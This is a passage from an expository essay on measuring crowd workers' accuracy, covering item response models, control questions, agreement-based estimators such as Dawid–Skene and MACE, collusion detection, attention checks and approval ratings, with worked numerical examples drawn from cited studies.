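Here θ is the worker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. That chance is 50% when the worker's ability equals the question's difficulty.

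The information a question provides about a worker is a²P(1 − P), a standard result for this model. It is highest when P is one half and close to zero when the worker is almost certain to be right. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the test's total information, so the estimate becomes more precise as total information increases.

Suppose an easy question has a difficulty of −2 and a slope of 1.5. For a weak worker with an ability of −2, P is 0.5 and the information is 1.5² × 0.25, or about 0.56. For a strong worker with an ability of +2, P is 0.9975 and the information is about 0.0056, a hundredth as much. Twenty such questions measure the weak worker's ability to within about 0.3 and the strong worker's to within about 3. The second estimate is useless if most of the pool lies between −2 and +2. To measure the strong worker as precisely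 as the weak one, the requester would need about 2,000 of these questions, or 20 with a difficulty of +2.

Yes-or-no questions are less informative because workers can guess. Wullschleger and colleagues describe a version of the model with a floor, the probability that a worker with very low ability gets the question right. With a floor of one half, a question provides a third as much information about a worker whose ability matches its difficulty as it would with no floor. More answer options would lower the floor.

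The formula for test length leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the control questions are so easy that ordinary workers get 97% right and the best get 99%. Fewer than ten questions are enough to catch a guesser, but telling the best from the ordinary takes about 500. If the questions were hard enough that ordinary workers got 60% right and the best got 85%, 32 questions would be enough to tell them apart.

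Requesters have several reasons to choose easy questions anyway. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written image captions, describes a fairly ordinary procedure on the CrowdFlower platform, which required workers to get at least 70% of control questions right. The researchers chose items they judged to be "clear exemplars" and revised or removed any that workers consistently got wrong. They then added more control questions from items on which all three workers had agreed, a method suggested in CrowdFlower's documentation.

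These steps are sensible, but each makes the test easier. When most workers get a question wrong, the requester can't tell from their answers whether the question is hard or the answer key is wrong. Dropping the question is the safe choice, especially if the requester might remove workers or refuse to pay them based on their scores. But it also removes some of the hard questions needed to identify the best workers.

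This supports the third premise, that testing for the low end takes little work and testing for the high end takes much more. Every test also needs upkeep. Joglekar and colleagues note that requesters must replace the questions often, because workers discuss them with each other. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also warns that workers notice and flag control questions when a small pool of them is reused. An easy question takes a minute to replace, but a hard one may take another hour of an expert's time.

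Paying experts for the test's answers may not guarantee that those answers are right. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) cites a study in which dentists looked for tooth decay in X-rays and often disagreed. If a requester used one dentist's answers to the disputed X-rays as a test, a high score might show only that a worker judged them as that dentist did.

### Where hard questions could come from

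The requester can use an adaptive test, which picks each new question to match the current estimate of the worker's ability. A worker who keeps succeeding gets harder questions, so they don't spend time on ones they are sure to get right. This can make the test much shorter, but only if the requester already has hard questions with known answers and knows how hard they are.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested how well item response models work without an answer key. They fitted the models to their six datasets using only the workers' labels, then again using the right answers, and compared the estimates. Estimates of workers' ability matched well on five of the six datasets. Estimates of difficulty matched less consistently, and estimates of the slope and the guessing floor matched even less well.

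A requester would need the missing pieces to build an adaptive test. The good results for ability are also less encouraging than they look for identifying the best workers. A correlation across all workers can be high because the model separates weak workers from strong ones, even if it ranks the strong ones in the wrong order.

Another reply is to pay experts to write hard questions. One expert's questions can test hundreds of workers, so the cost per worker may be small, at least until the answers leak. Requesters can sometimes make hard questions without being experts themselves by planting the difficulty. For example, someone who changes one step in a correct proof knows where the error is, even if they could never have found it themselves. This works well for testing whether people can find errors, but finding planted errors may not take the same skill as finding natural ones or choosing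 between two competent answers.

A requester can also ask about things that are hard to judge but easy to look up. For one of their datasets, Liu and colleagues had 155 students estimate the prices of 80 household items, which anyone can check in a shop. Another option is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the result, as forecasting tournaments do. The requester doesn't need to know the answers when writing these questions, and workers can't leak them.

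Testing people on future events is difficult because the outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the favourite wins 60% of games in a sport. Even a perfect judge of the teams will pick the winner only 60% of the time, and separating that person from a guesser takes 266 games. Liu and colleagues also used 386 people's predictions of the margins in 245 American football games, and treated professional bookmakers' predictions, rather than the actual results, as the right answers. This standard is less noisy, but it cannot identify anyone better than the bookmakers.

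These methods show that some tasks have hard questions with known answers. Such questions are most plausible for facts, prices and errors. The methods are much less useful for matters of taste, where waiting doesn't produce an answer and an expert can only give another opinion.

### Precision follows the budget

The calculations so far give every worker the same test, but a requester can learn a lot more about the best workers by spending more on them. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar, 2018) studies a method that does this as a side effect. It starts with two labels per item from random workers and estimates every worker's ability and every item's difficulty. It then repeatedly takes the item whose label is most uncertain, gives it to the worker who currently looks best among those who haven't labelled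 it, and updates the estimates.

In the first simulation, 8 good and 16 bad workers labelled 500 easy items and 250 hard ones. Everyone got the easy items right. On the hard ones, good workers were right 95% of the time and bad workers 54%, so only the hard items could distinguish good workers from bad. The method reached almost 100% accuracy after about 3,300 labels, whereas going through the items in order with random workers took about 5,500. It also identified the good workers sooner, within about the first 200 labels.

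The second simulation had 50 workers whose abilities varied continuously. The method again produced accurate labels quickly, and its ranking of the workers soon had a correlation of 0.93 with the true one. But its final ranking was slightly worse than those of the two simpler methods, which chose workers at random. Zhao and colleagues explain that the method gave so much work to the workers who seemed best that it collected little evidence about the differences among poor workers. They consider this a minor loss, since a requester mainly needs to know that those workers are poor.

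This reverses the usual pattern. Here the requester could roughly identify the bad workers but could not rank them, because the labels had gone to the good ones. This suggests that ranking the best workers is hard partly because of how requesters choose to spend their money. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues report correlations for the whole pool and do not say how accurately the method ranked the top workers.

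They acknowledge that an excellent worker who starts badly may never get another item. When they gave the apparent best worker only about half of the items and spread the rest over everybody, the final correlation rose to 0.96. They also tried the original method on labels from 20 Mechanical Turk workers, who had judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. It reached 75% agreement with expert judgements after about 500 labels, half as many as the simpler methods needed. This shows that the method saves money with real workers, but not whether it ranked them correctly.

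The same idea improves an ordinary test. Giving all 200 workers in the pool 133 questions takes 26,600 answers. Suppose the requester instead gives everyone 20 questions, then gives another 133 only to those who score 17 or more. About 62 people take the longer test, and the total falls to about 12,300 answers. The requester selects about 8 of the 10 excellent workers and 3 ordinary ones, so roughly three quarters of the selected group are excellent, compared with 59% when everyone takes the long test.

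At 5 cents an answer, this search costs a little over $600. One answer from the selected group is right about 88% of the time, and a majority of three ordinary workers is right 89.6% of the time. A requester willing to accept slightly lower accuracy could buy one answer per item instead of three, saving 10 cents per item and recovering the cost of the search after about 6,000 items, which could make it worthwhile for a large job. This estimate leaves out the cost of the 153 control questions, which must be hard enough that ordinary workers get a fifth of them wrong, and the cost of replacing them when the answers leak.

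## Judging workers by how far they agree with each other

Hard control questions take a lot of work to write and replace, so many requesters estimate quality from the workers' answers alone. If several people label the same items, someone who often disagrees with the rest is probably making more mistakes. This is a good way to catch people who answer at random, but it may not identify the best workers if the others tend to make the same mistakes.

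### What three workers' answers can reveal

Take two workers who make mistakes independently on yes-or-no items, half of which are "yes". Turn each worker's accuracy into a number q = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a guesser has a q of 0 and a perfect worker has a q of 1. The formula that Joglekar and colleagues use for the rate of agreement then simplifies to:

2 × agreement − 1 = q₁ × q₂

Workers who are right 90% and 80% of the time have q values of 0.8 and 0.6. The product is 0.48, so they agree on 74% of items. But a requester who sees only the 74% can't tell how accurate each worker is, because two workers who are each right about 85% of the time would agree just as often, and so would a perfect worker and one who is right 74% of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a low rate of agreement between two people does not show whether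 one of them is more accurate.

Adding a third worker makes it possible to calculate each worker's accuracy. Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products q₁q₂, q₁q₃ and q₂q₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives q₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so q₁ is 0.8. Then q₂ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and q₃ is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. These values correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

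The same figures would fit workers who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the method has to assume that people do better than chance. It also fails if worker 3 is guessing. A guesser agrees with each of the others half the time, which identifies the guesser but leaves no way to tell which of workers 1 and 2 is more accurate.

When mistakes are independent, measuring workers by agreement shrinks the gaps in accuracy between them by the same proportion at the top and bottom of the pool. If colleagues average 80% accuracy, a guesser agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 50% of the time, a worker at 80% agrees 68% of the time, and one at 90% agrees 74% of the time. Each gap is 60% of its original size, so detecting it takes more items. By the formula for test length, telling the guesser from the 80% worker takes about 78 comparisons, each with one colleague, compared with 25 control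 questions. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 616, compared with 133. Comparing each answer with several colleagues' answers would reduce the number of items needed.

### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

Real workers may miss a "yes" more often than a "no", so each needs two error rates. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why three workers are still enough to estimate these rates. With two workers, there are five unknowns (four error rates and the share of "yes" items), but the answers provide only three independent counts. With three workers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent counts. Three is also the minimum when there are more than two classes.

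The standard way to find these numbers comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often people who compile medical records make mistakes when nobody knows a patient's true condition. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery. The method works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at each item's class, usually from the votes.
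2. Treat these guesses as correct. Work out how common each class is and how often each worker gives each label to items of each class.
3. For each item, take each possible class in turn. Multiply how common the class is by each worker's probability of giving the label they actually gave, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

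Passonneau and Carpenter work through step 3 with an example of three workers, restated here in terms of comments. Suppose 20% of comments are offensive. Worker 1 calls 75% of the offensive comments offensive, but also 40% of the fine ones. The figures are 65% and 30% for worker 2, and 90% and 20% for worker 3. Workers 1 and 2 call a particular comment offensive, and worker 3 calls it fine. The score for "offensive" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for "fine" it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. After rescaling, the comment has only an 11% chance of being offensive, although the majority called it offensive.

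A spammer's answers make no difference here, as in Raykar and Yu's calculation of odds. Raw agreement lacks this protection, so when most comments are fine, it can rank someone who always answers "fine" above a careful worker, just as accuracy can.

Walter and Irwig applied the same kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs, and at least two of them reported it in 76 men. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76, so the first estimate of that reader's miss rate was 14.5%. The final estimate was 23.5%, because a majority vote counts every man with only one positive reading as healthy, while under the model some of them have the condition. By the final estimates, a man reported only by reader 1 has about a 27% chance of having the condition, compared with about 6% for a man reported only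 by reader 2, because reader 2 raised more false alarms.

Reader 2 had a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, compared with about 1% for the other two, with standard errors of half a point or less. The three readers' miss rates were 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, but their standard errors were 11 to 17 points because only about 5% of the men had the condition. Reader 2 therefore appeared to be the weakest, but there was not enough data to tell which of the other two was better.

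The method can also make a worker look perfect when there is little data. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that it often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom believable. They prefer a Bayesian version that starts with a weak assumption that workers are right 60% of the time. This assumption carries about as much weight as eight ratings per class, so a worker with a short perfect record gets a good score but not a perfect one.

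Passonneau and Carpenter applied the Dawid–Skene method to answers from 228 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers chose the right dictionary sense of 45 words, each in about 1,000 sentences, and each sentence received up to 25 answers. Trained students had already labelled the same words, but their agreement (alpha) was below 0.5 for 20 of them. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave its chosen sense a probability above 99% in 80% of sentences. The workers' labels cost 33 cents per sentence, compared with 70 cents for the students'. This is a strong argument for pooling many cheap answers, but the 99% figures assume that the workers made their mistakes independently. If most of them misunderstand a word in the same way, more answers will only raise the probability that the model gives to the wrong sense.

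### A simpler model of spamming

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model built specifically for spammers. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that a worker either tries or spams on each item, and that trying always produces the right answer. When spamming, a worker ignores the item and picks a label at random from their own fixed mix, such as "always the first option". The model estimates how often each worker tries. With four classes, it needs four numbers per worker, compared with twelve for Dawid and Skene's model.

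Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that had expert answers and between 34 and 164 workers each. They measured how well several ways of scoring workers correlated with the workers' true accuracy. The correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81 for raw agreement, between 0.13 and 0.80 for kappa, and 0.90 or 0.91 for the best version of MACE. That version started by assuming that most workers try either nearly all the time or hardly ever. Without this assumption, the correlation fell to 0.44 on the task where almost all workers were nearly always right.

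These results are good for recognising spammers but, like Wullschleger and colleagues' correlations, they are less informative about how well the method ranks the best workers. The model also cannot represent honest mistakes. On yes-or-no items, it treats a careful worker who is right 80% of the time as someone who tries on 60% of items and guesses on the rest. Hovy and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but they chose a simple model because one with many numbers to estimate can fit chance patterns in the data.

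They also describe a problem with using agreement to prune a pool of workers. Removing the worker who agrees least with the others always raises average agreement, however good that worker's answers were, so the requester has no natural point at which to stop. MACE instead keeps all the workers and gives them different weights.

### The assumption that good workers are alike

People often justify judging workers by agreement on the grounds that a question has many wrong answers but only one right one. If two workers give the same answer to a question with 50 options, the most likely explanation is that both know it. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. On these questions, two independent workers who are each right 80% of the time will both be wrong, and so agree, on 4% of items.

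Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement neither implies accuracy nor follows from it. Two people who always choose the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly and have a kappa of 1. If two people are each right 90% of the time on items of which 95% belong to one class, they agree on 82% of items. They would agree on 76% by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.25.

Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, turn the idea that good workers resemble each other into a theorem. They call it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark about happy families. For workers who estimate numbers, take a worker's error to be the average squared distance from the truth. The worker's expected squared distance from the other workers is then:

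own error + average error − 2 × own bias × average bias

If the workers' biases cancel out, the last term is zero and each worker's distance from the others is their own error plus a constant. Suppose workers estimate the price of a lamp without bias, with a standard deviation of $2 for ordinary workers and $1 for an expert. An ordinary worker's expected squared distance from other ordinary workers is 4 + 4 = 8, and the expert's is 1 + 4 = 5. The expert is closer to the crowd, which is consistent with the principle.

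Now suppose ordinary workers also overestimate the price by $10 on average. Each has an error of 104, so the distance between any two of them is 104 + 104 − 2 × 10 × 10 = 8, the same as before. The expert has an error of 1 and no bias, so the expert's distance from each ordinary worker is 1 + 104 = 105. A requester who screened workers by their distance from the others would dismiss the expert first.

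Meir and colleagues also show that a requester who assumes nothing about biases can conclude very little, and only about the worst workers. If one worker's error is more than nine times the average and another's is below average, the first will be farther from the crowd in expectation. No smaller multiple guarantees this. The factor of nine comes from the range of distances that shared bias allows. If the average error is μ, a worker with exactly average error can have an expected distance anywhere from 0 to 4μ, while one with nine times the average error must be at 4μ or more. A perfect worker's expected distance is exactly μ, which is within the average worker's range, so distance alone can't show which of the two is perfect.

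Even this guarantee is often of no use for yes-or-no tasks, where a worker's error is the share of answers they get wrong. If the average worker is wrong more than 11% of the time, nobody can be wrong nine times as often. But the theorem describes the worst case. In tests on real and simulated data, Meir and colleagues got more accurate pooled answers by giving more weight to workers whose answers were closer to everyone else's.

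### When most workers share a mistake

Suppose seven of every ten yes-or-no items are easy and three mislead most people. Ordinary workers are right on 90% of the easy items and 20% of the misleading ones. An expert is always right. In a large pool of mostly ordinary workers, the majority answer will be right on the easy items and wrong on the misleading ones.

An ordinary worker matches the majority on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87% of items, while the expert matches it only on the plain items.

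| Worker | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer who guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 69% | 87% |
| Expert | 100% | 70% |

Agreement scores still identify the spammer, but they rank the expert below the ordinary worker when more than one item in nine is misleading. At exactly one in nine, the expert and the ordinary worker tie.

The three-worker formula also fails here. Two ordinary workers agree with each other on 77.8% of items, and each agrees with the expert on 69%. From these figures, the formula estimates an accuracy of 87% for each ordinary worker and 75% for the expert. Dawid and Skene's method has the same problem in a pool like this. It starts with the majority's answers, so it counts the expert's correct answers to misleading items as mistakes and gives the expert less weight in the next round.

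The result can depend on how many workers in the pool are experts. If more than 37.5% were, the majority would be right even on the misleading items, and experts would agree with it more often than other workers would. Agreement may therefore identify the best workers quite well in a carefully vetted pool, where requesters have less need to use it to remove spammers.

Walter and Irwig warn about this problem in medicine, where they think clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. An observer who does not share those errors may then look less skilled than the others. They say their X-ray results are consistent with shared errors by readers 1 and 3, in which case reader 2 may not have been the weakest. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example from language work, where people marking names in text tended to overlook the same difficult ones.

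When a crowd disagrees with experts, the crowd is not necessarily wrong. In 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", Passonneau and Carpenter's trained students chose the sense of fulfilling a want or need, while the largest group of crowd workers chose the sense of satisfying a condition. The next version of the dictionary dropped the second sense. The workers may simply have drawn a hard distinction differently from the students.

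### Finding an expert whom the majority outvotes

One remedy is to also ask people what they think others will say. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people give than the group predicted. People who know that a question is misleading can often foresee that most others will get it wrong, while those who are misled expect others to agree with them.

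Suppose the right answer is "no", but 80% of workers say "yes". Those who say "yes" predict that 10% of people will say "no". Those who say "no" know that the question misleads most people, and predict 20%. The average prediction for "no" is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. Since 20% actually say "no", that answer is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. A requester could score workers against answers chosen this way, so that experts would no longer lose credit for being in the minority.

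The method fails if the people who are right do not know that they are in a minority. If those who say "no" in this example predict that 60% of others will agree with them, the average prediction is 20%, which equals the actual share, and neither answer is surprisingly popular. It also can't recover an answer that nobody in the pool knows. Asking for predictions adds work to every item, and a worker who doesn't read the items can make up both numbers. (Where people differ in taste, an unexpectedly popular answer need not be a better one.)

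Another remedy is to estimate how difficult each item is, so that a mistake on a hard item counts less against a worker. Passonneau and Carpenter say this would have been more realistic than their own model and would have made the estimates of workers' accuracy less certain. Estimating difficulty works best when people guess on hard items, because the answers then split evenly and the requester can see that the item is hard. If 80% of ordinary workers agree on the wrong answer to a misleading item, and 90% agree on the right answer to a plain one, a model without an answer key is likely to treat the misleading item as a slightly harder plain one and still choose the wrong answer.

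There is also some evidence that modelling difficulty adds little to the accuracy of the labels. On one of Hovy and colleagues' tasks, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, MACE and an earlier model that included difficulty were both right on 93% of items. This comparison covers a single dataset and does not show how well either model ranked the workers.

With four or more workers per item, a requester can test whether mistakes are independent, because there are more counts than unknowns. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may miss real dependence, and that a bad fit can have causes other than dependence. A requester who found shared mistakes would still not know which workers made them.

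A small number of expert answers helps much more. In the example with ten items, an ordinary worker gets a randomly chosen item right 69% of the time, so only about 5% of ordinary workers would get eight such items all right, while every expert would. If the pool had 190 ordinary workers and 10 experts, about 10 ordinary workers would pass along with all the experts, and a second set of eight items would remove nearly all of those ordinary workers. The test can be this short only because the experts are perfect and the ordinary workers are often wrong.

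Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, describe a system for labelling work at Meta, including tasks such as drawing boxes around objects. An auditor also labels a few items, and these labels are treated as correct. They are used to fit a straight line that converts a worker's average similarity to other workers into an estimated accuracy. A line has only two numbers to estimate, so a few audited items are enough. On one dataset, a version of the system matched the accuracy of a simple baseline using 81% as many labels.

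In the example with misleading items, however, no upward-sloping line can rank the expert first. A line through the spammer and the ordinary worker puts the expert's accuracy at about 60%. The requester also has to score workers directly on the audited items, and the 2024 system can combine the two estimates.

Average similarity can also hide specialised skill. Suppose some workers always recognise items of class A and guess on class B, while others do the opposite, and the two classes and kinds of worker are equally common. Every worker is right 75% of the time and has an average similarity of 62.5% to the rest. But when a specialist in A says "B", they are always right, because they never mislabel an A. To detect such skill, the 2024 system estimates accuracy separately for each label a worker gives.

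### Workers who copy or collude

Workers can share mistakes by accident, but they can also copy each other's answers or agree on them in advance. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) presents two ways to score workers' reputations when some may be doing this. Both methods assume that most workers are honest, and use only the items on which workers disagree.

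For each disputed item, the first method splits a penalty of 1 equally among the workers who said "yes" and another penalty of 1 equally among those who said "no". Each worker in the larger group therefore receives a smaller penalty. A worker's score is their average penalty.

Colluders can beat this method by outnumbering the honest workers on the items they attack. Suppose 50 honest workers label 10 items each, giving each of 100 items five correct answers. Eight colluders then give the wrong answer to all 100. On every item, each honest worker who labelled it receives a penalty of 1/5, and each colluder receives a penalty of 1/8. The colluders look more reliable even though honest workers make up most of the pool.

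The second method gives the whole penalty for each side of a disputed item to one worker on that side, instead of dividing it. It chooses workers to spread the penalties as evenly as possible, then adds up each worker's total. In the example, 100 penalties fall on 50 honest workers, who get 2 each. Another 100 fall on eight colluders, who get 12 or 13 each and now stand out. The drawback is that honest people who do a lot of work also build up large penalties.

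Jagabathula and colleagues tested their methods on five real datasets by discarding the labels of up to 10 suspected workers before pooling the rest. This improved accuracy by an average of 9.8% across six ways of pooling labels. Removing outliers can therefore be worthwhile, but the improvement doesn't prove that those workers were colluding. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of deliberately wrong labels in any dataset they had collected.

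No method that judges workers by their agreement can catch every group of colluders. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, even when honest workers never make mistakes, colluders can choose answers that make them indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest workers. A requester who has only the labels could then do no better than guess at random. Jagabathula and colleagues also define the correct answer to a subjective task as the majority opinion of the population, so an expert who disagrees with most people counts as wrong.

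A few experts in a large pool can look very much like a group of workers who copy each other, because both groups agree closely among themselves and depart from the majority on some items. Control questions with known answers can tell them apart, because experts will share hardly any mistakes. On 50 yes-or-no control questions, two independent workers who are each right 80% of the time will make about two of the same mistakes. If one copied everything from the other, they will share about ten.

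## How poor workers are caught, and how they get through

Requesters usually screen workers with simple checks, such as a trick question, a minimum completion time or a minimum approval rating, rather than with statistical models. Each check catches one kind of poor worker fairly well but misses others.

### Checks inside the task

Some attention checks tell workers which option to tick. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* calls these trap questions. It also describes speed-bump questions, which take a moment's thought. For example, one says that a man couldn't lift his son "because he was so weak" and asks who was weak. Someone who picks at random among five options passes one trap question a fifth of the time, but all three of three less than 1% of the time. Someone who skims the page for odd-looking instructions can pass all three and still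 guess on the real items.

The checks also remove some honest people. If careful workers miss one check in 20, 14% of them will miss at least one of three. Allowing one miss cuts the share removed to under 1%, but lets through a tenth of the random guessers.

A minimum completion time catches people who submit before they could have read the task, but the requester has to know how long honest work takes, and estimates can be far off. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), Jonathan Kummerfeld paid workers 80 cents to rate how positive or negative ten pieces of text were, which he expected to take 4 minutes. Three workers who reviewed the task online reported earning about $22, $48 and $51 an hour, which means they finished in about 130, 60 and 57 seconds. A requester who refused any work done in under a third of the expected time would have paid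 only the first. The other two may have been careless, but Kummerfeld concluded only that people were faster than he had expected.

He used a gentler check on another task, asking anyone who tried to submit in less than 75 seconds to look over their answers. A fast, honest worker loses a few seconds this way but still gets paid. A dishonest worker can get past any minimum time by leaving the page open.

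Asking the same question twice catches people who answer at random but misses those who always say yes, because their answers always match. On five repeated yes-or-no items, a random worker matches all five earlier answers only 3% of the time. Contradictions can also reveal that several people are using one account. In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, Eickhoff and de Vries describe a survey in which some accounts submitted several forms with conflicting ages, marital statuses and places of origin, and say they suspected that offices full of people were each sharing one account.

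Runs of identical answers are easy to spot, but an honest worker can produce them. If 2% of comments are offensive, a batch of 20 contains none about two thirds of the time, and a perfect worker will then mark all 20 as fine. A cheat can also score well by always giving the same answer. Eickhoff and de Vries point out that somebody who calls every web page irrelevant to a search will usually be right. One plainly relevant page among the control questions would catch this person.

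Requesters do better with several checks, because different checks catch different people. *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students* removed 62 of 421 survey submissions, 27 for taking less than two minutes, another 32 for failing an attention check, and 3 more for giving uniform answers. A time limit alone would have missed 35 of these. The respondents were students rather than paid workers, so the proportions may be quite different on a crowd platform.

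### Tasks that are harder to fake

A requester can also try to make cheating unprofitable. Eickhoff and de Vries tested this in 2010 on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. They inspected samples of 200 submissions and judged whether each worker had made an effort, based on known answers, agreement with other workers, completion time and a trick question about whether the page was in English.

Researchers classed 38% of workers as cheats in the familiar task of judging search results, but only 2% in a newer task that asked people to judge whether web pages were suitable for children and to describe their own experience. Adding control questions lowered these figures to 29% and 1.5%. The researchers concluded that tasks requiring more thought deter cheats. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in several ways, and cheating may be harder to recognise when the questions call for more opinion.

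They then changed only the layout of the search task. When workers judged ten searches against a single page, 29% cheated. About 20% cheated when they judged one search against ten different pages, and about 17% did when both the search and the page changed each time. The samples are too small to show that the last change helped, but the fall from 29% to 17% is unlikely to be chance. Switching makes it slower to click through a batch without reading. It also slows honest workers, so a fair requester would have to pay more per batch.

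Admitting only workers from developed countries cut the share of cheats much further, to about 5%. But the batch took almost a week instead of several hours. Eickhoff and de Vries preferred to improve the task design rather than exclude more than 80% of the world's population.

### Why approval ratings can exclude but not rank

Using an approval rating takes the requester less work than any of these checks, because other requesters have already judged the worker. However, Eickhoff and de Vries note that requesters often accept every answer and filter out the bad ones later, so a cheat's rating rises along with everyone else's.

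This pushes ratings towards 100%. Suppose requesters reject only one in 20 pieces of bad work:

| Worker | Share of work that is bad | Approval rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 100% | 95% |
| Careless | 20% | 99% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 99.75% |
| Excellent | 1% | 99.95% |

A minimum rating of 97% would exclude only the spammer. By the formula for test length, telling the spammer from the careless worker takes a record of roughly 170 tasks, while telling the ordinary worker from the excellent one takes roughly 3,500. This assumes that all requesters are equally strict. If the excellent worker works for a strict requester, their rating may be lower than the ordinary worker's.

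Workers with low ratings also tend to leave, since most of the better tasks are closed to them. They became so scarce on Mechanical Turk that a survey could collect hundreds of responses from highly rated workers in two days but only a few dozen from low-rated workers in ten days. Requesters could set a minimum rating but couldn't see individual ratings, so they couldn't have used them to rank workers.

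Ratings are still useful for excluding poor workers. On Mechanical Turk in the early 2010s, about a third of workers rated below 95% failed at least one of three common attention checks, compared with under 3% of those rated above 95%. Eickhoff and de Vries found that raising the minimum from 95% to 99% hardly changed the share of cheats. About ten years later, however, Kummerfeld found consistently poor work from workers rated below 99%. The tasks were different, and Kummerfeld measured the quality of the work, not cheating. Ratings may also have risen between the two studies.

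Workers can fake a good record too. Eickhoff and de Vries describe people who posted cheap tasks as requesters and then completed them as workers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook.

Many requesters also demand a minimum number of accepted tasks, often 5,000 or more. In accounts Kummerfeld collected from Reddit, workers took a median of 2.25 months to reach 5,000. At 20 hours a week, that is almost 200 hours, in which a worker would earn about $500 at the median wage he cites ($2.54 an hour), compared with about $1,400 at the US federal minimum wage. The paper's abstract describes the work as full-time, which would roughly double the hours and the earnings. Kummerfeld calls this qualification labour,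 because newcomers do badly paid work mainly to become eligible for better work.

To see whether the requirement was worth it, Kummerfeld gave two tasks to groups of workers with different records. In one, 216 people marked every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word document. The other was the sentiment task, which 224 people did. Most groups had 14 or 15 members.

On the harder task, fewer than a quarter of workers with approval ratings below 99% reached his standard for good work. Among those rated 99% or higher, workers with more accepted tasks did better. On the sentiment task, low-rated workers again did worse, but among the highly rated, workers with a middling number of accepted tasks did worse than those with fewer or more. The two readings of this study mentioned earlier are therefore both partly right, since the approval rating mattered on both tasks but the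 effect of the number of accepted tasks depended on the task.

Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 tasks without much loss of quality, which would save newcomers about 100 hours. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a substantial difference between them. If 10 out of 15 workers do well, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 42% to 85%. Many people also opened the harder task but declined it, especially in the groups that did well, so some of the apparent benefit of experience may come from knowing which tasks to avoid.

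A follow-up was limited to workers rated at least 99% and with at least 1,000 accepted tasks. Even with this fairly strict filter, only 60 of 92 did good work. Kummerfeld suggests using a short paid task with low entry requirements to choose workers for the main job.

### Spammers who answer like everybody else

A requester who has only the labels must look for spammers in the pattern of answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well this works on tasks where honest people disagree. They needed datasets in which somebody had already identified the spammers and kept their answers, and found only two such datasets among the 22 they considered.

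In DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of 350 conversations with an AI system on a three-point scale. The dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters (15%) as spammers. The other dataset, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers by Huang and colleagues, had 207 people's answers to 16 questions on a seven-point scale. Of those people, 40 (19%) were marked as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues scored every worker with three filters. The first was MACE, the model of spamming described earlier, and the second was the worker's average kappa with everyone else. The third, CrowdTruth, also rewards agreement but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed increasing numbers of the lowest-scoring workers and compared the results with removing workers at random. They measured how accurately each filter separated spammers from the rest, how varied the remaining answers were, and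 how far each item's average answer moved from the non-spammers' average.

In DICES-350, 85% of the people are not spammers, and in the survey 81% are not, so a filter that removes nobody classifies those shares of people correctly. Removing a spammer adds one correct decision and removing an honest person subtracts one, so a filter improves on this accuracy only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

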